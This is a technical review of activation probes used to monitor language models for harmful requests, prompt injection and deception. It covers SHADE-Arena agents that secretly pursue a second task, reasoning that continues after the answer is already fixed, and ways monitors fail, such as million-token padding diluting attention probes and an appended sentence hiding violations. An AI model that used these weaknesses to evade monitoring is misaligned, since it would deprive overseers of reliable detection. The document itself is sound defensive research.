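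A probe can predict a model's unstated answer from a single activation if it always reads the same position, as Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso found in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026). They tested five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four yes-or-no tasks and read only the last token before the reasoning starts, which is the colon in "Let's think step by step:". A difference-of-means probe on that token predicted the eventual answer with an AUROC of at least 0.988 on two of the tasks, judging whether a sentence contains an anachronism and whether a social act is acceptable. On logical deduction, where most of the models gained a lot from reasoning, the AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88.

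A linear probe has a much easier task when it reads one fixed position than when it must apply the same vector at thousands of positions, from the middle of a sentence to the end of a paragraph. This suggests that the attention probe's advantage on DeepSeek-R1 comes from finding the informative positions or from combining them. The tasks are also hard to compare directly because they differ in the number of choices, two versus four.

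Boppana and colleagues used their probe to study what they call performative reasoning, in which a model keeps writing out steps although its answer no longer changes. In a response to a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave the final answer over 90% confidence from the first step, while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In another response, about Python, the probe's prediction switched at about the point where the model wrote about a difference between Python versions.

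To measure this more generally, they compared the probe with a second language model that read the chain of thought and named the answer it was heading for. On MMLU-Redux, the probe was far ahead at the start and the reader gradually caught up. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder graduate-level science questions, the two improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, their average difference in improvement per step was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. (Part of the early gap follows from the reader's instructions, which told it not to solve the question and to give no answer until the text leaned towards one.)

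### Reading an answer or working it out

A probe may be accurate because the model already represents the answer, or because the probe has learned to work out the answer from other information the model represents. Researchers studying how language models represent grammar met this problem before safety researchers did. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure part of it.

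Their probes had to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, choosing from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. If "dog" drew the tag for adverbs, it was an adverb in every sentence, in training and in testing. No language model represents such an invented rule, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

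$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

They ran this on ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, hidden layer of 1,000 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, hidden layer of 10 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on the real task but differ on the random tags. The large MLP can memorise almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer removed much of this ability while barely reducing accuracy, but dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, didn't reliably help.

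Boppana and colleagues ran a similar-looking test, training the same attention probe on random labels. It scored 28.24%, no better than guessing. They conclude that their probes are "reading out information rather than performing separate extra computation".

If every question gets its own random letter as a label, a probe's chance-level accuracy doesn't show how much the probe can compute. The letters in the training set give no information about the letters for new questions, so any probe will score at chance, even one containing a complete language model that solves each question from the text. Hewitt and Liang's random tags, by contrast, can be learned because the same words appear again in the test. Chance accuracy on the random letters does rule out certain faults in the experiment, such as a scoring error that produces high accuracy whatever the labels are.

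*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a control task more loosely, as random labels for inputs, and omits the condition that the labels follow a rule the probe could memorise. For DeepSeek-R1, a closer equivalent of the original test would give each of the 57 subjects a random letter and keep it fixed in training and testing. A probe that did well would show that it can recognise a subject and look up a memorised letter.

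Even a proper control task measures only memorisation, which is one of several things a probe might do on its own. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random tags don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has a single tag in the control, so the best solution is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where the measure gave the wrong result. Its probe reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other test had found the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations, which accounts for the effort of extracting a property as well as the final accuracy.

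A control is more informative if it tests for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching an activation from a chain of thought into the model will recover the answer. Patching works more often with activations from early positions, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link between label and activation. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 on Qwen2.5-7B.

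### What an attention probe could compute by itself

The probe on DeepSeek-R1 is very unlikely to be working out the answers itself. It has only one query vector and a value vector for each answer letter, too few parameters to store the facts of 57 subjects, and it scores each token separately. It also reached 67.8% on GPQA-Diamond without further training, which would be unlikely if it had memorised patterns in the MMLU-Redux questions.

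The probe could, however, do the last step of working out the answer itself. Suppose the model has read a question, and the activation at the end of each option holds an estimate of how well that option fits: 0.2 for A, 0.9 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.1 for D. A probe that weights these four tokens equally and adds each estimate to the score of the matching letter will predict B, even though none of the four activations contains the conclusion that B is best. The model may compare the options only later, during its reasoning, in which case the probe has predicted the answer before the model has worked it out.

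A last-token probe can't combine evidence from several tokens, so it can find the answer only if the model has already combined the evidence at that token. The linear probe's failure therefore casts doubt on the claim that DeepSeek-R1 had settled on an answer early. Boppana and colleagues take the failure to mean that the model's belief is present only at certain tokens. This is plausible, because a language model's attention layers can fetch the answer from an earlier token when they need it. But the linear probe would also be expected to fail if the answer were not stored anywhere yet. The attention probe's weights could help decide between these explanations. If most of the weight falls on one token, and that token's values alone give the right letter, the attention probe didn't have to combine evidence from several tokens.

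Boppana and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1 without the probe, by cutting off its reasoning at various points and making it answer immediately. On MMLU-Redux, these forced answers usually matched the eventual one from early on, so the model could produce its answer long before the chain of thought revealed it. However, it may have worked out the answer only when asked, since it runs through all its layers again to respond.

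Cox and colleagues also tested whether their probe's direction influences the model's answer. Adding the direction to the activations while the model reasoned flipped the final answer more often than adding an equally long vector at right angles to it. They needed this comparison because any large disturbance can damage the reasoning, and a model reduced to guessing flips half of its yes-or-no answers. The experiment shows that the direction influences the answer, which prediction alone could not show. Cox and colleagues regard prediction and causal influence as necessary, but not sufficient, for calling the direction a representation of the answer.

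For an operator who filters harmful requests, it makes little difference whether the probe reads the answer from the model or computes some of it itself. The filter has to separate harmful from harmless texts in real traffic, and the probe's own computation can help with that. The source of the answer also matters little when a probe is used to save computation. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning once the probe's confidence reached 95% and used the probe's answer, which saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the accuracy.

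Claiming that a probe detects deception or belief requires further evidence. A false statement is a lie only if the model represented it as false and asserted it anyway. A probe that combines cues about whether a statement is true would flag both lies and honest mistakes. On a test set in which every false statement is a lie, it would get the same AUROC as a probe that reads the model's belief. To tell the two kinds of probe apart, researchers need to include texts in which the model is sincerely wrong and report how often the probe flags them as deceptive.

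## What extra heads, hidden layers and model layers add

Developers have added heads to probes, put hidden layers before the pooling step and let probes read several layers of the language model at once. Each addition lets a probe do more of the computation itself and helps it fit its training texts, but doesn't guarantee better detection on new ones. The simplest way to look for a benefit is to test probes on texts that resemble the training texts, because generalization to unfamiliar material then matters less.

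### One head, two heads, eight heads

EleutherAI compared attention probes with one, two and eight heads on two groups of datasets. Mean-pooled probes generally beat last-token probes on the first group, which contains eleven public collections, including news articles, product reviews, questions from bank customers and jailbreak prompts. Last-token probes generally do better on the second group, Neurons-In-A-Haystack.

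On the first group, a single-head probe beat the mean on some datasets and lost to it on others, while the eight-head probe beat it on most. Going from one head to two helped about as much as going from two to eight. On Neurons-In-A-Haystack, one head was enough to beat the mean, but eight heads did not clearly beat the last token. EleutherAI concludes that attention probes mostly match either the mean or the last token, whichever suits the dataset.

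Some of the gain from extra heads may come from faster training. At the start, every head weights all tokens equally, so the probe's output depends only on the sum of the heads' value vectors. AdamW's steps don't shrink as heads are added, so with eight heads that sum can move eight times as far per step as a single value vector. If 500 steps were too few to train one head, eight heads would have done better even if they all learned the same thing. Training a single head for longer or at a higher learning rate would test this.

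Kramár and colleagues found no benefit from using more than 10 heads. On public datasets, their MultiMax probe, in which each head takes its highest token value, had a median AUROC of 0.979 with either 10 or 20 heads. The rolling-window attention probe had a median of 0.979 with 10 heads and 0.978 with 20.

### Why a probe can fail to learn a rule it contains

The result on Neurons-In-A-Haystack looks odd, because an attention probe with a steep enough position bias is a last-token probe. Either training doesn't reach that setting, or a probe that fits the training texts well doesn't generalize to the test texts.

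In a long text, if the tokens' attention scores differ only by the position bias, a slope of $m$ gives the last token a share of $1 - e^{-m}$ of the weight, so the slope has to grow to about 3 for a 95% share. At a learning rate of 0.001, for example, AdamW would move the slope by about 0.5 in 500 steps, which gives the last token only 39% of the weight. A higher learning rate would reach a slope of 3 sooner but would also make the query and value vectors change faster.

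The slope also needs a reason to grow. For one text and one head, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m} = (p-y)\sum_t a_t\,(s_t - f)\,t$$

On a harmful text, this raises the slope only if later tokens tend to have higher values than earlier ones. The values come from a value vector that starts out random and learns mostly from the average activation over the text. A direction that separates harmful from harmless texts by their average activations may not separate them by their last-token activations. The last token might then look uninformative until the probe already gives it most of the weight, and training would not push the probe to do that.

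Even with perfect training, the attention probe could do worse than a last-token probe on new texts. Activations in Gemma 2B have 2,048 entries, so for a yes-or-no question an eight-head attention probe has about 33,000 weights and a last-token probe about 2,000. The extra weights can fit accidental patterns in the training texts. The attention probe also has to learn where the evidence is from the same labels, while the last-token probe is already fixed to the right position.

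### Hidden layers

The strongest results for a larger probe on familiar data come from an appendix in which Kramár and colleagues used public datasets instead of their cyber-misuse task. They trained each design on Gemma 2 9B activations, with 100 seeds per dataset. Their attention probe had ten heads and a shared MLP in front of them. The table gives its median AUROC over the seeds, next to results for logistic regression from Kantamneni and colleagues and for a linear probe that Kramár's team trained.

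| Dataset | Attention with MLP | Logistic regression | Team's own linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short descriptions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Virtue ethics | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Deontology | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| News: technology | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| News: politics | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| News: entertainment | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Justice | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
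| Commonsense morality | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Median | 0.983 | 0.951 | 0.814 |

(The paper is not consistent about these medians. Its text gives 0.975 for attention and 0.944 for logistic regression, and its section on seeds gives 0.933 for attention. The text also mentions 12 datasets where the table has nine.)

The attention probe matched or beat logistic regression on every dataset, but almost half of the total gain came from commonsense morality. The average gain on the other eight datasets was just under 0.02. Two designs with more complex architectures, which an automated search had found for the cyber-misuse task, also reached a median of 0.983, so their extra complexity did not help here.

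It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the hidden layers in the attention probe's MLP, because the probe also differs from the logistic regression in its ten heads, pooling rule and training code. The standard probes of Kantamneni and colleagues read only the last token. Their attention probe scored 0.86 on commonsense morality and 0.965 on the news datasets, compared with 0.94 and 0.98 for the new one. Kramár and colleagues suggest that the MLP may explain the difference on commonsense morality, since the earlier attention probe had none. But the earlier probe also had only one head, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the MLP either.

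In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that hidden layers made probes worse at detecting prompt injection. Using agent runs on AgentDojo, they tested whether probes could detect a planted instruction in the latest result from an AI agent's tools, such as an email or a web page. The probes read a single token, at the point where the model is about to respond, so they did not pool across tokens.

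The researchers trained linear and MLP probes at four layers of Qwen3-8B. The linear probes scored between 0.948 and 0.972, and the MLP probes between 0.892 and 0.947. A residual MLP, which adds its input to the output of its hidden layer, averaged 0.897, compared with 0.964 for the linear probe.

This result is compatible with those on public datasets, because the test data here differed much more from the training data. The probes were trained on eight combinations of attack, task environment and agent instructions, and tested on 16 others in which all three were new. A hidden layer can help a probe learn patterns specific to the eight training combinations, and those patterns are useless or harmful on the other 16.

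The training settings may also have put the larger probes at a disadvantage. Dong and colleagues varied the learning rate only for the linear probe and used 0.0001 for all designs in the comparison. Raising the linear probe's rate from 0.0001 to 0.003 at a batch size of 64 lowered its average AUROC from 0.969 to 0.919, about the same loss as from adding a hidden layer. Overfitting to the eight combinations could explain both losses, in which case an MLP trained for fewer passes might have done better, but the researchers did not test this.

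Two other studies found that the effect of a hidden layer depends on the task. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which examines when a model's chain of thought influences its answer, an MLP was about 7 percentage points more accurate than a linear probe on a three-way classification. When the probes only had to detect whether the model had bypassed its reasoning, both were about 80% accurate, and the linear probe had the higher AUROC. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained both kinds of probe on formal tasks such as parity (deciding whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones). At the model layers that mattered most, the MLP's advantage was negligible.

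The 7-point gain may also come from a difference in class balancing, which *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* describes for the linear probe but not for the MLP. Balancing usually lowers accuracy on common classes. If the three classes differed in size, it could have reduced the linear probe's overall accuracy even if both probes had learned equally useful boundaries.

### Reading several layers of the model

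A probe that reads one layer depends on the developer's choice of layer. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) presents a probe that reads every layer. It first pools the tokens within each layer into one vector, then pools those vectors into a single vector and applies a linear classifier.

They built three variants, each of which uses the same method in both stages:

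- Fixed pooling takes the mean or the maximum. The only learned weights are in the final classifier.
- The scoring gate takes a weighted average, as an attention probe does. Each layer has its own query vector for weighting tokens, and one more query vector weights the layers.
- Self-attention lets the tokens within a layer exchange information before pooling, as a language model's own attention layers do, and then does the same with the layer vectors. It compresses the activations first to save weights.

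Unlike the attention probes described so far, the self-attention variant can learn relations between tokens that the language model has not already represented.

The researchers measured detection with F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged texts that really are harmful, with the detection rate:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{detection rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{detection rate}}$$

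The table gives F1 in percent on two safety datasets, ToxicChat and WildGuardMix, with the number of learned weights for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Variant | Learned weights | ToxicChat, Llama-3.2-3B | ToxicChat, GPT-OSS-20B | ToxicChat, Qwen3-30B-A3B | WildGuardMix, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pooling | 3,000 | 73.5 | 77.4 | 73.2 | 82.8 |
| Scoring gate | 100,000 | 80.5 | 79.2 | 80.9 | 86.0 |
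| Self-attention | 35 million | 84.5 | 86.2 | 83.8 | 88.6 |

The order is the same in every column, so the differences are unlikely to be due to one language model or to chance. It also held on three sentiment and emotion datasets, though the gains varied widely. On film reviews, accuracy rose only from 94.1% with fixed pooling to 95.2% with self-attention. On a dataset with several emotion labels, it rose from 69.2% to 87.7%, and the scoring gate alone reached 84.6%.

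The best variant is large for a probe. In a timing test with Llama-3.2-3B, self-attention raised the time per prompt from 26 to 40 milliseconds, and the scoring gate raised it to 31 milliseconds.

Meyoyan and Del Corro attribute the gains mainly to the probe reading across tokens and layers, rather than to its size. Their experiments can't settle this, because none of the variants reads a single well-chosen layer. Fixed pooling weights every layer equally, including the earliest ones, so it is a weaker baseline than the usual mean-pooled probe on a middle layer. The scoring gate's gain could come from weighting the tokens, the layers or both. Moving from the gate to self-attention adds 350 times as many weights but covers the same tokens and layers, so that part of the gain can't come from reading in more places.

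The scoring gate is also more limited than an ordinary attention probe. It passes each attention score through a tanh function, which keeps the score between −1 and 1, so one token can have at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the weight of another. In a text of 100 tokens, no token can get more than 7% of the total weight. The gate still succeeds on ToxicChat, which shows that mild reweighting can be enough, at least on prompts like these.

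The same limit applies to the layer weights. With 29 layer vectors, the tanh function caps any layer's weight at 21%, so the gate could not have relied on one layer even if that layer held all the evidence. The researchers take the lack of a dominant layer as a sign that evidence of toxicity is spread over the model's depth, but the cap rules out a dominant layer in any case. Toxic prompts did draw above-average weight to the later layers, from about the 17th onwards.

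Two studies that joined the activations of several layers into one long vector found no benefit. Dong and colleagues did this with three neighbouring layers, and the linear probe's average AUROC fell from 0.964 to 0.956. Bakker and Louizos used every layer. Their linear probes did about as well as on a single layer, and their MLP probes did worse on both safety datasets.

Joining 32 layers of 4,096 entries each gives a vector of about 131,000 entries, and an MLP with 64 hidden units needs over 8 million weights to process it. Bakker and Louizos had only 600 training texts. The two-stage probe avoids the longer input by averaging the layer vectors instead of joining them, and even its largest variant learned from thousands of examples.

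Whether a large probe helps may depend on the amount and variety of its training data. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, labelled by whether the model states something it believes to be false. Their largest probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and attends across tokens and layers in turn. The strongest probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, a test in which AI agents secretly pursue a second task, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions.

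Hollinsworth and colleagues report that more training data and larger probes improved detection. But their linear and MLP probes read only one token, while the larger designs read all tokens of the last two messages, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of reading more tokens. They also drew every training set evenly from all 28 sources, so their results show the effect of more transcripts but not of more varied ones.

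The two-stage probe gives similar evidence. Meyoyan and Del Corro trained on WildGuardMix, which has about 89,000 examples from many sources, and tested on ToxicChat. Fixed pooling reached an F1 of 53.3, the scoring gate 64.8 and self-attention 72.9. The largest probe therefore generalized best to the new dataset, whereas the MLP probes of Dong and colleagues, trained on only eight combinations, generalized worst. Overfitting to limited training data could explain this reversal, but the studies differ in too many ways to prove it.

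### Changing only the pooling rule

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* offers an unusually clean test of pooling. Its probe is a difference of means on Llama-3.2-1B activations, which needs no optimiser, so no learning rate or stopping rule can favour one pooling rule over another. The probe classifies whether a described case complies with a written rule, for example on data protection. The AUROC is an average over 20 regulatory domains.

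| Pooling rule | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last token | 0.952 |
| Mean over the response only | 0.932 |
| Maximum | 0.885 |
| Mean over all tokens | 0.853 |

Changing the pooling rule changed AUROC by up to 0.099. Reading a different part of the layer changed it by at most 0.004, and making the class averages more resistant to outliers changed it by at most 0.001. The two lowest scores are poor, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.896.

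Averaging over the response alone recovered four fifths of what the mean over all tokens had lost. Most of the loss therefore came from including tokens that had little to do with the answer (much like the template tokens that Bajwa and Poesio excluded by hand) rather than from averaging itself. The study did not include an attention probe.

The winning last-token probe did well because the texts ended with the case description. When the researchers put the rule at the end instead, its AUROC fell to 0.668. Adding one compliant-sounding sentence to the end of a text made the probe miss 72.4% of the violations it had caught before, while the same kind of change made the word-counting classifier miss only 3.4% of those it had caught. Adding a sentence at the beginning made almost no difference. The ranking in the table therefore applies to texts that end with the case description.

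Other rules work better on other tasks, even when the texts are short. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* looked for environmental, social and governance topics in sentences. The last token worked best for environmental topics, and the maximum worked best for social and governance topics. For sentiment, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* found that the mean scored 0.006 to 0.015 higher than the last token in three models, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

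Changing the input can matter more than changing the pooling rule. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tested probes for malicious requests on datasets absent from training, adding a short instruction to the end of each prompt before reading the activations. Adding an instruction improved every type of probe on average, including attention and MultiMax probes. With the instructions that worked, the probe types differed by about one percentage point of AUROC or less. An instruction that only set up a choice between A and B, without naming malicious intent, came within 0.3 points of one that named it.

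This may be because the added text prompts the language model to gather the relevant information at the end, where any pooling rule can use it, which would make a learned query vector less useful. The gains were smallest for Qwen3.5, where probes already scored about 0.95 without the added text.

### When better training looks like better architecture

The last column of the table of public datasets shows how much training alone can lower a probe's score. Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe with the same code and settings as their attention probe, and its median AUROC was 0.814. Ordinary logistic regression, which also separates the classes with a flat boundary, reached 0.944 according to the paper's text. On the virtue ethics dataset, the linear probe scored 0.67 and logistic regression scored 0.99. Someone who saw only the team's probes would have concluded that this dataset needs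 a complex probe.

The researchers explain that they had tuned their settings for probes with at least 10 or 100 times as many weights as a linear probe. For Gemma 2 9B, a linear probe has 3,584 weights, while the attention probe with its MLP has about 370,000. At the low learning rate they used, training can change each weight only slightly. The larger probe's output can still change considerably, because many small changes add up and multiply across its layers. The linear probe has far fewer weights and no further layers to amplify the changes.

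The variation between seeds supports this explanation. Fully trained linear probes should barely differ from seed to seed, because their loss is convex. But among the designs tested, the linear probe gained the most from choosing its best seed, 0.014 AUROC over the median seed. This suggests that its runs stopped well before the minimum.

The undertrained linear probe also led Kramár and colleagues to overestimate how much architecture matters. They write that it matters about ten times as much as the seed on these datasets, because the best attention probe leads the linear probe by 0.109, while choosing the best seed adds only 0.011 on average. With logistic regression as the linear baseline, the lead in the table shrinks to 0.032, so architecture may matter only about three times as much as the seed. They trained the linear probes in their cyber-misuse tests with the same code, so the leads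 over linear probes in those tests are probably similarly overstated.

EleutherAI saw a smaller effect of the same kind. It trained mean-pooled probes with AdamW and with LBFGS, an optimiser that uses an estimate of the loss's curvature to choose its steps and is well suited to small convex problems. The eight-head attention probe beat the AdamW-trained mean probes on every dataset, but beat the LBFGS-trained ones on only most of them. Using AdamW for everything would have overstated the benefit of attention, even though giving both designs the same optimiser would have looked fairer.

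Poor settings can hurt the complex probe just as badly, as Boppana and colleagues found when they varied the learning rate of their attention probe on DeepSeek-R1.

### What a fair comparison needs

Probe designs of different sizes need different learning rates and numbers of training steps, so comparing them under identical settings can be unfair. Each design should get its own search for good settings, with about the same number of attempts, on validation texts not used in the final test. Researchers can also check a linear probe against a standard logistic regression program trained on the same pooled activations. If the program scores clearly better, they need to fix the probe's training before comparing it with anything else.

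The probe designs must also use activations from the same tokens and layer, unless the researchers are testing the choice of tokens or layers. A mean probe on the whole conversation and an attention probe on only the reply would differ in their input as well as their pooling.

To find out which part of a probe helps, researchers have to change one part at a time. For the public datasets of Kramár and colleagues, four probes would separate the effect of the MLP from that of learned pooling:

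| | Mean pooling | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| No MLP | Linear probe, properly trained | Attention probe |
| MLP | MLP probe | Attention probe with MLP |

The appendix compares only the bottom-right design with linear baselines. If the MLP probe with mean pooling also reached 0.98, learned attention would add little on these datasets. If it stayed near 0.95 and the attention probe without an MLP reached 0.98, the hidden layers would be unnecessary. The two parts could also help only in combination, and testing either one alone would not reveal that. Repeating the grid with one, two and eight heads would show whether extra heads still help when the probe has an MLP.

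Comparisons should also vary the number of training texts, because the ranking of the probes can change with it, as it did in McKenzie and colleagues' tests of probes for high-stakes interactions. A result at one training-set size is therefore weak evidence of which probe would work best for a developer with a tenth as many examples.

A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 AUROC needs an uncertainty estimate that covers both the choice of seed and the choice of test texts. For the test texts, researchers can draw many random samples and score both probes on each one, as in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*.

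## Why attention probes miss harmful text in long inputs, and the designs that find it

The weights in an attention head add up to 1, so every token added to a text reduces the weight on the others. This hardly matters in a message of a few hundred tokens, but some language models accept a million tokens at once, so a user can attach one harmful request to many files of harmless code. An attention probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on much shorter texts missed 87.9% of the attacks in such prompts.

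### How length dilutes the weights

Suppose one token in a 1,000-token text has an attention score of 2 and a value of 3, while the other 999 have scores of 0 and values of −1. The exponential of the score is 7.39 for that token and 1 for each of the others, so it gets 7.39/1,006.39 of the weight, or 0.7%. The output is about −0.97, close to the −1 it would be without the token. In a text of ten tokens, the same token would get 45% of the weight, and the output would be about 0.80.

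More generally, suppose $k$ tokens have attention scores that are higher by $\Delta$ than those of the other $n-k$ tokens. To get a share $c$ of the weight, they need a lead of

$$\Delta = \log\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{n-k}{k}\right)$$

One token needs an attention score 6.9 higher than the other tokens' to get half the weight in an input of 1,000 tokens, and 13.8 higher in an input of a million. If a request has 100 tokens with the same score, each needs a lead of 9.2 for the request to get half the weight among a million. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the input length, and *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives the same growth for the attention layers inside language models.

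The required lead grows only logarithmically with the length of the text, but the probe's query vector is fixed after training, so the actual lead doesn't grow. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that softmax weights must then spread out as the text gets longer. If the highest and lowest attention scores differ by at most $\delta$, no token in a text of $n$ tokens can get more than $e^\delta/n$ of the weight. With a difference of 10, that limit is 2.2% for a text of a million tokens.

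Training on short texts does little to increase the lead once it is large enough for those texts. In a 1,000-token text, a lead of 9.2 gives one token 91% of the weight. The output is then close to that token's value, so the gradient that would increase the lead further is small. In a million-token text, the same lead gives the token less than 1% of the weight.

Dilution alone explains why an attention probe misses a harmful request at the very start of a long prompt. Later tokens don't affect earlier activations, so the request's activations, values and attention scores are the same whether or not a million tokens of code follow it. The added code changes only the request's share of the attention weight.

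Dilution inside the model may be a second problem for a request that comes after the code, because the model's attention layers also use a softmax. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) traces retrieval failures at this scale to such dilution. One of several remedies it examines multiplies the attention scores by $s \log n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $s$ is a tuned constant. A token whose original score is at least $\Delta$ higher than every other token's then gets at least $n^{s\Delta}$ times the weight of any other. If $s\Delta \ge 1$, it keeps at least half the total weight at any length.

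An attention probe could use this correction too, but updating its output for each new token would then take more compute. The multiplier changes with every new token, which changes the relative weights of all the earlier ones, so a monitor would have to store each token's attention score and value and recompute the weighted sum each time. Kramár and colleagues instead changed how the probe combines the token values.

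### Taking the highest value

The MultiMax probe replaces the weighted average with a maximum. As in their attention probe, a shared MLP first turns each activation $h_t$ into a shorter vector $y_t$. Each head then takes its highest token value, and the probe adds up the results:

$$f = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \max_{t}\; v_k^\top y_t$$

In the example above, a single head would return 3 whether the text had ten tokens or a million. The formula has no query vectors, because a token's value alone determines whether it contributes to the output.

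The drawback is that the values are noisy, so the highest one rises with the number of tokens. If the values in harmless text were independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest would average about 1.5 among ten tokens, 3.2 among 1,000 and 4.9 among a million. A threshold that suits short texts will therefore produce false alarms on long ones.

Extra heads can make this worse. Going from 1,000 tokens to a million raises each head's maximum by about 1.6, so the sum rises by 16 for ten heads and by 32 for twenty. If the heads vary independently, the normal variation in their sum grows only with the square root of the number of heads, so the shift due to length increasingly outweighs it. (Real token values are neither independent nor normally distributed, so these numbers only show the direction of the effect.)

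### Averaging within short windows

Rolling means are a compromise between the average and the maximum, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* applies them to a linear probe's scores even during training. The rolling-window attention probe of Kramár and colleagues combines them with learned weights. For each window of $w$ tokens that ends at position $t$, a head computes

$$\bar{s}_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} e^{r_j}\, s_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} e^{r_j}}$$

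where $r_j$ is the token's attention score and $s_j$ its value. The head keeps the highest $\bar{s}_t$, and the probe adds up the heads. The standard version has ten heads and windows of ten tokens.

Each window's average uses only the tokens inside that window, so the length of the text can't dilute it. The token in the example raises its window's average to 0.80 however long the text is. Monitoring also takes little memory, because each head stores only the last ten attention scores and values and the highest average so far.

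Averaging also reduces the noise that causes false alarms. With equal weights and the same random values as before, the highest window average in a harmless text of a million tokens would be about 1.5, compared with 4.9 for single tokens. A harmful passage of ten tokens, each with a value of 3, would still score 3. The benefit shrinks when the attention weights are very unequal, since one token can then largely determine its window's average.

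In an ordinary attention probe, the query vector can give a whole irrelevant passage almost no weight. A rolling-window probe loses this ability because the weights within each window add up to 1, so every passage receives full weight, even one where a token has a high value by accident. A single head in a rolling-window probe also can't combine evidence from two distant passages, although different heads can pick different windows.

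He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, argue that softmax and maximum rules both let a few tokens determine the score. Their probe averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows instead of using only the highest. Training also penalizes uneven scores among the suspicious windows of harmless texts. At a 1% false positive rate, this method raised the detection rate for biological and chemical weapons requests by 35.55% relative to strong baselines.

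However, neighbouring windows share most of their tokens. A single token with a very high score lies in 16 consecutive windows and could fill all eight places, so an alarm doesn't necessarily rest on several pieces of evidence. The penalty may account for part of the gain. The conversations also averaged about 3,000 tokens, so the result doesn't show how the rule performs on a million tokens.

### Cyberattack requests in million-token prompts

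Kramár and colleagues tested their designs on requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They left some kinds of text out of training to measure how well each probe works on unfamiliar input.

| Test texts | Used in training? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | Yes |
| Harmless security questions, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked | Yes |
| Harmless security conversations with several turns | Yes |
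| Ordinary long prompts | No |
| Short attacks, under 10,000 tokens | Yes |
| Attacks that develop over several turns | Yes |
| Long attacks | No |
| Attacks combined with known jailbreaks | No |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | No |

(The paper's count of its 3,175 training texts lists no harmless security questions or conversations, so it is unclear how many the probes learned from.)

The ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. To build them, the researchers took coding requests, had Gemini name related code repositories, and added the code from those repositories before or after the request. They built the long attacks similarly, placing the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. A probe therefore can't tell the two apart by length or the presence of code. But because all the long prompts contain code, the test doesn't show how often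 a probe would flag a long novel or contract.

The published results match this formula for the researchers' weighted average of error rates:

$$E = \frac{50\,F_{\text{ordinary}} + 2\,F_{\text{security}} + 5\,M}{57}$$

$F_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the average false positive rate on the two sets of ordinary requests, and $F_{\text{security}}$ is the average on the two sets of harmless security texts. $M$ is the share of attacks missed, averaged over the five attack sets. Missing every long attack adds 1.75 percentage points to $E$, as much as flagging 4% of ordinary long prompts does.

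The researchers set every threshold on short texts. The table gives each design's errors in percent.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 6.18 |
| Linear, exponential moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 8.63 |
| Attention | 87.9 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.53 |
| Trained with attention, used with MultiMax | 0.0 | 44.0 | 8.4 | 21.93 |
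| MultiMax, 10 heads | 0.4 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 5.35 |
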